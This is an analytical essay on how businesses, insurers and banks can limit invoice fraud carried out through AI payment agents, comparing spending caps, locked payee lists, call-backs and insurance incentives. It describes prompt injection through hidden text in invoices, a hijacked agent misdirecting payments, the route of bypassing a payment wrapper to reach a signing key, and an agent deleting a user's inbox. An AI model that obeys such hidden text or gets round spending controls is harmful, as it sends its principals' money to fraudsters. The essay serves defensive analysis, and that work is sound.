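*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes one implementation of spending limits for agents that pay websites through Coinbase's x402 protocol. Before signing a payment, the agent's software checks the price against three limits: one for each payment, one for any 24-hour period and one for each website. If the payment would exceed a limit, the software blocks it and records why. It also rejects duplicate payments.

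Stantchev planned to require several parties to approve payments above a set amount, but left this out of the first release. He measured how well the software removes personal data from payment requests, but did not test its spending limits. Checking a payment against a limit is simple, so the main risk is that the agent bypasses the check. The software wraps the ordinary x402 client, and an agent that could reach the wallet's signing key directly could pay without using the wrapper.

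Spending caps limit losses but don't prevent them. A $10 daily limit would not have stopped an agent from buying the fake $3 licence key that Zscaler found, but it would have blocked a fourth purchase that day.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money a hijacked agent could misdirect under different limits. In its example, a firm owes payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. It approves the usual recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows one switch to an alternative. It then decides to switch the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the payment software can verify that decision.

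If the firm caps the total that can go to alternatives, the cap must be at least 12 units, or the firm's own switch would fail. A hijacked agent could then send the 12-unit payment to the old recipient and all three smaller payments to alternatives, misdirecting all 24 units. If the firm instead allows only one payment to an alternative, the agent can misdirect the 12-unit payment and one smaller payment, for a total of at most 16 units.

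More generally, if the firm limits the agent to *q* switches of recipient and a switch doesn't change the amount paid, the agent can misdirect at most the sum of the 2*q* largest payments. In larger simulated batches, limiting the number of switches instead of the amount reduced the worst case by roughly 3% to 17%. Only waiting for verification reduced it to zero, and some payments can't wait. All the recipients in this model are accounts the firm has approved, so a fraudster would profit only if he controlled one of them.

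In the company case, a limit of $50,000 per payment would block the $250,000 transfer, but the fraudster could send five smaller invoices. A daily limit of, say, $125,000 would give the company until the next day to notice the fraud. If it noticed in time and its social engineering cover applied, the insurer would pay $100,000 and the company would bear only its $25,000 deductible.

### Delays, name checks and human approval

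A deployer can hold the first payment to any new account for a few days. Medidata sent nearly $4.8 million to fraudsters and discovered the fraud two days later, so a three-day hold might have saved the money. But a hold only helps if someone uses the time to check the payment, and it could make a genuine payment late.

A name check such as the UK's Confirmation of Payee takes seconds. The deployer should have ordinary software stop the payment when the names don't match, because hidden text could cause the agent to ignore the result. This will also stop some legitimate payments, such as those to a supplier that trades under a different name from the one on its account.

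Human approval is most useful when it is rare, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jetlagged. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read public information freely, asking for a quick confirmation of some internal changes, and requiring stronger approval for wire transfers.

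Approvers can also be deceived, as they were at Medidata and American Tooling. An approval screen that shows only the agent's summary, such as "routine payment to existing supplier", gives the approver little chance of noticing a fraud. The screen should show the supplier's stored account number next to the new one, and ordinary software rather than the agent should fetch both.

Firms often require approval only above a certain amount, which lets the £900 invoice through. Requiring approval for payments to any new or changed account would catch it. The approver should then phone the supplier on a number already on file, as many insurers already require. The agent must not be able to edit that number either.

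### Which controls would have stopped the payments

| Control | £900 small-business payment | $250,000 company payment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to resist prompt injection | Probably stopped | Probably stopped if the invoice had hidden text, but not if an email gave false details | Possibly a dearer model |
| Input filter | Possibly stopped | Possibly stopped if there was hidden text | Some false alarms |
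| CaMeL, with account numbers only from supplier records | Stopped | Stopped | Fewer completed tasks, and policies to maintain |
| Payee list the agent can't edit | Stopped | Stopped | Someone must add each new account |
| Payee list the agent can edit | Not reliably stopped | Not reliably stopped | Little, but little protection |
| Cap of £1,000 or $50,000 per payment | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the fraudster splits it | Larger bills wait for a person |
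| Three-day hold on new accounts | Stopped if someone checks | Stopped if someone checks | Late payments |
| Name check that blocks mismatches | Stopped, unless the fraudster supplies a matching name | The same, if the bank offers a check | Some honest payments stop |
| Human approval above £1,000 or $50,000 | Not stopped | Possibly stopped | Staff time on every large bill |
| Call to the supplier's stored number | Stopped | Stopped | Staff time, and a wait for the supplier to answer |

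The reliable combination that takes the least staff time is probably a payee list the agent can't edit and a phone call before anyone adds or changes an account. Suppose a company pays 500 invoices a month, and ten involve new or changed bank details. At 15 minutes per call, the checks take two and a half hours a month, and the agent still pays the other 490 invoices by itself. Having an employee spend two minutes approving every invoice would take nearly 17 hours.

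## Whether insurers' requirements would make agents safer

It costs a company fairly little to keep a payee list that the agent can't edit and to confirm each change to it by phone. Many companies still won't adopt these controls unprompted, either because they don't expect fraud or because an insurer would bear part of the loss. Insurers can push companies to adopt such controls, and cyber insurers have been trying to for two decades. Their record suggests that getting a company to buy a control is easier than getting it to use the control well.

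### The insurer's tools

An insurer's influence begins with the application form, where the insurer might ask whether an agent can release payments and who approves new payees. Depending on the answers, it can refuse cover, charge more, raise the deductible or make cover conditional on a particular control. During the policy year it can look for weaknesses and send warnings. After a loss it can help to recall the money, find out how the fraud worked and insist on changes before it renews the policy.

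*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists most of these tools and adds safety research and lobbying for stricter laws, which affect more than a single customer. US car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

An exclusion can also push a company to take care. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compares three early cyber policies, all of which excluded losses if the customer had failed to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade its security.

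### When a company would pay for a control

Suppose a control costs *c* a year and cuts the yearly chance of losing an amount *L* from *p0* to *p1*. On average it saves (*p0* − *p1*)*L* a year, so it is worth having if *c* is less than that. But a company that bears only a share *u* of the loss saves *u*(*p0* − *p1*)*L*, so it will adopt the control if *c* is less than that amount plus any reduction in its premium.

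In the company case, *L* is $250,000. The social engineering sublimit leaves the company with $150,000 of that, so *u* is 0.6. The other figures are invented. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of paying a fraudster in a given year, and a control costing $3,000 a year cuts that chance to 0.5%. The control reduces the total expected loss by $3,750 a year, which is more than it costs. The company's share of that saving is $2,250, so it won't pay for the control unless its premium falls by more than $750 a year.

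Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard". It doesn't require anyone to be reckless, since a finance director who turns down the $3,000 control has calculated correctly.

The insurer's expected claims fall by $1,500, from $2,000 to $500, so it could offer a discount of $1,000 and both sides would gain. The result depends heavily on which cover applies:

| How the policy treats the $250,000 loss | Company's yearly gain from the control | Insurer's yearly gain | Discount the company needs |
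|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | $3,750 | $0 | None |
| Social engineering, $100,000 sublimit | $2,250 | $1,500 | More than $750 |
| Computer fraud, full limit | $375 | $3,375 | More than $2,625 |
| Social engineering, paid only if the control was in place | $4,250 | −$500 | None |

The last row shows the effect of a verification condition. Without the control, the company would bear the whole $250,000 loss, so its expected loss is $5,000 a year. With the control, it has a 0.5% chance of losing $150,000, an expected loss of $750. The $4,250 difference exceeds the control's $3,000 cost, so the insurer doesn't have to offer a discount. The company would pay as much as $4,000 for the control, although the control reduces the total expected loss by only $3,750, because it also lets the company claim on its insurance.

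This works only if the company knows about the condition and expects the insurer to enforce it. With these figures, the company would skip the control if it thought the chance of enforcement was below 37.5%. Many companies presumably never make the calculation, because the person who buys the insurance doesn't set up the agent.

The condition also leaves the insurer with no immediate financial reason to remind the company to make the required phone checks. Once it has sold the policy, the insurer expects to pay $500 a year if the company makes the checks and nothing if it doesn't. An insurer that wants to keep its customers may remind them anyway, but a condition of cover puts nearly all the pressure on the deployer.

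Discounts have a different weakness, because the insurer has to know whether the control exists. If it takes $1,000 off the premium of any company that ticks a box saying it has the control, a company gains $250 a year by adopting the control and $1,000 by ticking the box without adopting it. If the insurer threatens to refuse claims after a false answer, a company that lies has a 2% chance each year of losing $100,000 of cover. That is an average loss of $2,000 a year, so honesty becomes the better choice.

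Some rewards are also worth less than they seem. Insurance Journal's *Agency Vows Lower Cyber Insurance Deductible for Multi-factor Verification* (2019) reports that Coalition offered to halve a customer's largest deductible, by up to $10,000, if the customer required multi-factor authentication on business email and still suffered a fraud through a compromised account. If the insurer in the company case made a similar offer for the $3,000 control, the company would collect $10,000 more on a computer fraud claim. With a 0.5% chance of such a claim each year, the offer would be worth $50 a year. It would add nothing to a social engineering claim, because the loss would exceed the sublimit under either deductible.

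### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

A common principle in the economics of law places a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to avoid it. When an agent is tricked, that party may well be the supplier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supplier with 1,000 business customers could build a locked payee list into its product for $500,000 a year. That is $500 per customer, compared with the $3,000 each would spend on its own.

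The supplier usually bears almost none of the loss, though, because its contracts limit what customers can recover. The deployer's insurer has no contract with the supplier, so it can only charge more or refuse cover when a company uses an agent without a locked list, and hope that enough customers then ask the supplier for one.

The deployer can still prevent some frauds more cheaply than anyone else. It knows the phone numbers of the businesses it pays, and it decides whether the agent may accept new bank details by email. A rule that put the whole loss on the agent's supplier would give the deployer little reason to make such decisions well.

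### What happened when cyber insurers required controls

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, is the best-documented case. Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly from 2019, and insurers responded by requiring certain security controls for cover. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that between 90% and 100% of organisations in Marsh's data had adopted MFA by 2025. Insurers very probably sped up its adoption, though others recommended it too.

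The effect on losses is much less clear. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to US insurance regulators, cites research in which multi-factor authentication (MFA) cut the compromise of accounts with leaked passwords by 98.56%. But it also cites a comparison of 11 controls in which MFA had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims.

That comparison comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The broker matched organisations' answers to a long security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the likelihood of a claim among organisations without the control by the likelihood among those with it. A result above 1 suggests the control helps.

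| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| MFA for remote logins | 1.25 |
| MFA for administrators' accounts | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three kinds of MFA together | 1.44 |

Organisations with only one kind of MFA had little or no advantage, while those with all three kinds did somewhat better. With a ratio of 1.44, a 2% chance of a claim would fall to about 1.4%. That reduction of about 30% is useful, but much smaller than 98.56%. An attacker who can't get into one account may find another that the company forgot to protect, or may not need a password.

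None of these figures comes from an experiment. Organisations that expect attacks may be keener to adopt MFA, which would make it look less effective than it is. The figure of 5.58 may overstate the effect of enforcing secure settings, because 96% of organisations said they did so and the few that didn't were probably careless in other ways. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so its ratios don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

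Seymour and Woods explain that an insurer can safely charge less to companies with MFA even if MFA does nothing, as long as careful companies tend to have it. But if the insurer wants to reduce losses by paying careless companies to install MFA, it has to work.

Requirements can also encourage companies to adopt a minimal version of a control. Scott Stransky, who led the Marsh McLennan research, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies put MFA on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". A later study by his team, Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), found that organisations with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those with weaker MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) notes that because nearly everyone now has MFA, having it distinguishes organisations less than it once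 did. Insurers that want more from the requirement would have to ask how well MFA is installed.

There is less evidence on call-backs. Wells, of the broker WTW, says the best way to check changed payment details is to phone a known number, but this is expert advice rather than a measurement. The 2023 Marsh McLennan study did not include call-backs among the controls it examined.

Court cases suggest that requiring a call as a condition of coverage doesn't guarantee a proper check, even with hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake. The Children's Place had a policy that required a call, but did not allege that it had made one. The chief executive of SJ Computers left a voicemail and paid before anyone called back. However, such cases show only the failures, because a company that calls its supplier and discovers the fraud has no loss to sue over.

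### Whether insurance changed companies' behaviour overall

*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurance companies, includes Dingchen Ning's account of his study of one of the largest US insurance brokers. Ning combined the broker's records for 2019 to 2022 with security scores that specialist firms produce by scanning a company's systems from the internet. For 2021 and 2022 he also had companies' own descriptions of their security, so he could compare companies that meant to apply for cover with companies that obtained it.

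Companies' own answers helped predict which of them obtained cover. The outside scores did not, although such scores can help predict incidents, and they made no meaningful difference to premiums. Insurers controlled their risk mainly by capping the amount of cover, especially for large companies. A company that improved its security would therefore have seen little reduction in its premium.

Ning found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance, which is reassuring about moral hazard but does not mean that insurance made them safer. He also cautions that many insurers may not have had access to the scores, and that the firms producing the scores sometimes adjust them after an incident, which makes them less useful for deciding whom to insure.

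Surveys are more favourable to insurers. Pain and Romanosky cite one by the security company Delinea, in which 96% of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, by Sophos, 76% had increased their security spending to apply for cover. Both firms sell security products, and their surveys measure what companies bought rather than how many attacks failed.

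Insurance may do more good after an attack than before it. In the theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance usually reduced a firm's spending on prevention but increased its efforts to limit the damage afterwards. For a payment to a fraudster, limiting the damage means contacting the banks within hours, and an insurer with a staffed hotline could help a small finance department do that. But customers have to know the help exists. In a survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, 32.5% of respondents were unaware of any free risk management services in their cyber policy.

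### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether insurers can do some of a regulator's work. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can, sometimes better than the government. An insurer collects information about accidents to set prices, and can also use it to tell customers what to do. It also loses money when it is wrong, whereas a government inspector generally doesn't.

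History provides some support for the idea that insurers' requirements would make agents safer. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Its standards for electrical equipment are an obvious model for AI agent standards.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known sceptics. In Trout's account, they point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or taught policyholders to avoid lawsuits by ticking boxes and concealing information. They also regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, not a way of improving behaviour. In the company case, a $25,000 deductible preserves some of the incentive the company had before buying the policy, but creates no new one.

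Trout tries to reconcile the two sides. He accepts that insurance weakens the incentive to take care, but argues that it can still reduce harm where that incentive was already distorted. For example, a house fire can spread to the neighbours' homes, so each owner spends too little on fire safety. An insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to correct this.

Trout's argument is less encouraging for payment fraud than for house fires. In the company example, the money is the company's own, so without insurance it would bear the whole loss and buy the $3,000 control without being required to. On that view, an insurer's requirement can at best restore an incentive that its own policy weakened. Trout expects insurers to achieve most with catastrophic risks and much less with small, frequent ones.

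But the sums hold only if the company knows the odds. Suppose its finance director thinks the yearly chance of fraud is 0.4%, and that the control would cut it to 0.1%. She would value the control at $750 and turn it down even without insurance. An insurer that has seen fifty such frauds can correct her estimate, or refuse to cover the company until it adopts the control. This is probably the most useful thing insurers could do for agent payments, but they can do it only if they know more than their customers do.

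Schwarcz makes the sceptical case again, this time about AI, in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), written with Josephine Wolff. They write that US officials hoped in 2012 that cyber insurers would identify the best security practices and reward them with lower premiums. Most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry, because assessing its security was too difficult. The sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took them by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, and want the government to require testing and incident reports now.

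In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on a few controls to require, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude pricing restrains risk, because a company that does more of something dangerous pays more. Trout works for AIUC, the company behind a safety standard for agents, though he finished the underlying research before joining.

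Crude insurance pricing can change what a company does, but it doesn't help much here. If the premium rises with the number of invoices the agent pays, the company may give some of them back to a clerk, but it still has no reason to lock the payee list for the rest.

### Why agents are a harder case

Trout points out that the shortage of claims involving agents matters less than a similar shortage did for nuclear power, because anyone can cheaply attack a working AI system and see what happens. For payment fraud, though, the result depends on what the agent can access as well as on the model. Testing the vendor's demonstration account won't show whether a particular company lets the agent edit its supplier records.

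Reconstructing a failure is also difficult. Li, an actuary, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to establish what the agent had done and why, because such agents keep limited records and may behave differently when given the same task twice. If an insurer doesn't know whether hidden text or an ordinary error caused a payment, it can't advise its other customers on how to avoid a similar one.

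Agents can also change during a policy year. A company that applied for insurance in January 2026 might have replaced its model twice by December, or its supplier might have done so without telling the company. The new model may well resist attacks better, but nobody will have checked how it behaves with the company's own tools. This is a good reason for insurers to concentrate on controls outside the model, such as a payee list that the agent has no credentials to edit, because these still work after the model changes.

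Written questionnaires are a poor way to assess agents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to turn it on for some older accounts. Similarly, a company may say that a person approves every new payee without realising that the agent can also pay through a second bank connection that skips the approval. Someone has to test the system to find this out. An insurer could ask the company to attempt a payment to an unlisted account and show that the system refuses it. This would take a few minutes, and the insurer would learn more from it than from a page of answers.

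Low sublimits make even that effort hard to justify. In the company case, the insurer gains at most $1,500 a year from the control, so a proper technical test of the agent that cost $5,000 would exceed what the insurer could gain from this customer in a year. Trout finds that insurers generally put more effort into preventing losses when limits are high and the customer is a large business. The small-business owner, with £900 at stake, can expect only a form to fill in.

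Customers also have only a weak financial incentive to improve their security. Pain and Romanosky note that saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. A locked payee list costs far less than $100,000, but the premium for $100,000 of social engineering cover is also far below that, so insurers have little room to offer a discount.

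A shared test would solve part of the problem. If 1,000 policyholders used the same agent, a $5,000 test would cost $5 per policyholder. But if one insurer paid for the whole test, it would also help its competitors, who could read the results or copy its decisions. This is the main argument for a common standard.

### What insurers and standards ask for in 2026

There is no settled list of questions about agents. In an article for a professional association, Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, reports the observations of Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers. He says insurers are considering whether a company has a policy on using AI, who can reach its data and whether its staff know about social engineering. He is also starting to see them look for:

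- call-backs and stronger authentication, as a defence against deepfakes
- human review when AI helps to communicate with clients
- restrictions on putting sensitive data into public AI models
- logs and audits of what AI systems produce

Leledakis could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive factor in whether a company gets cover. The items on his list also suggest that insurers still think mostly about deceived employees and chatbots. An insurer could learn much about an agent that pays invoices only from the logs, which wouldn't stop a payment.

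Besides the tests and audits in their proposed insurance system, Trout and colleagues want the industry to develop a standard application form and a rating schedule for agents, like those that fire insurers use for buildings. Their report cites one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's (the insurers' staff who decide whom to cover) thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but many underwriters are probably too relaxed about AI risk.

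AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is the most developed attempt to fill the gap. Its requirements for agents cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. They include outside testing against adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, and safeguards to stop an agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways, both of which are directly relevant to payments.

A certificate would still leave the insurer unsure how safely an agent is set up, because the supplier normally seeks the certificate for its product, while the deployer decides which mailbox and bank account to connect. An agent could pass every test and then accept a fraudster's account number from an ordinary email because its owner had told it to take account numbers from emails. AIUC has an interest in the standard, so insurers should also compare certified agents' losses with those of other agents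 as soon as they have the data.

Meanwhile, some insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The paper calls this regulation "by withdrawal".

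In the simple model, an exclusion gives the deployer the full incentive to take care, because the deployer bears the whole loss. A company that understood this would buy the $3,000 control at once. But the exclusion doesn't include advice on which controls work, and a company that doesn't read its renewal documents will change nothing until the insurer rejects its claim. A condition such as "we cover payments by AI agents only to accounts on a list the agent can't edit" would give nearly the same incentive and also specify the control the company needs.

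### Pressure from banks

Banks could also push deployers to make their agents safer, and in Britain they may have more reason to. Suppose a UK bank has 50,000 small-business customers whose agents each have a 2% yearly chance of paying a £900 false invoice, and that a control would cut this to 0.5%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the reimbursement scheme covers deceived agents, which is uncertain. An owner who would bear only the £100 excess would save an average of £1.50 a year, so she has almost no financial reason to adopt the control. Her bank, which pays £400 of each loss, would save an average of £6 per customer, or £300,000 a year in total. It could profitably spend £200,000 a year on a system that holds agents' payments to new accounts until the owner approves them.

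The scheme therefore weakens the customer's incentive more than most insurance would, but it puts a large share of the loss on a bank, which can protect thousands of customers at once. The bank sees every payment as it happens, whereas an insurer may hear from its customer once a year. The bank can also enforce a payee list in software that an invoice cannot alter. Fraud fell after the scheme began, and Frontier Economics attributes the fall partly to reimbursement. This suggests that banks respond to the incentive when people, rather than agents, make the payments.

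A bank knows less about the deception than an insurer could. It sees an account number and an amount, but not the invoice, so it can't tell the agent's supplier which hidden text fooled the agent. An insurer that investigates the claim might find out. A bank can also refuse all payments made by agents, which is easier than making agents safer. That would prevent both the fraud and the honest use of agents, unless customers responded by giving agents the customers' own passwords, which would be worse.

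When the customer is a company, a US bank saves little by preventing the loss, because Article 4A usually leaves it with the company. A customer's refusal of a safer procedure also helps the bank's defence, so the bank has good reason to offer an approved-payee list but much less reason to make the customer accept it. The company's insurer could press the company to accept the list, at almost no cost, by asking on the application form whether the bank offers one and whether the company has turned it down.
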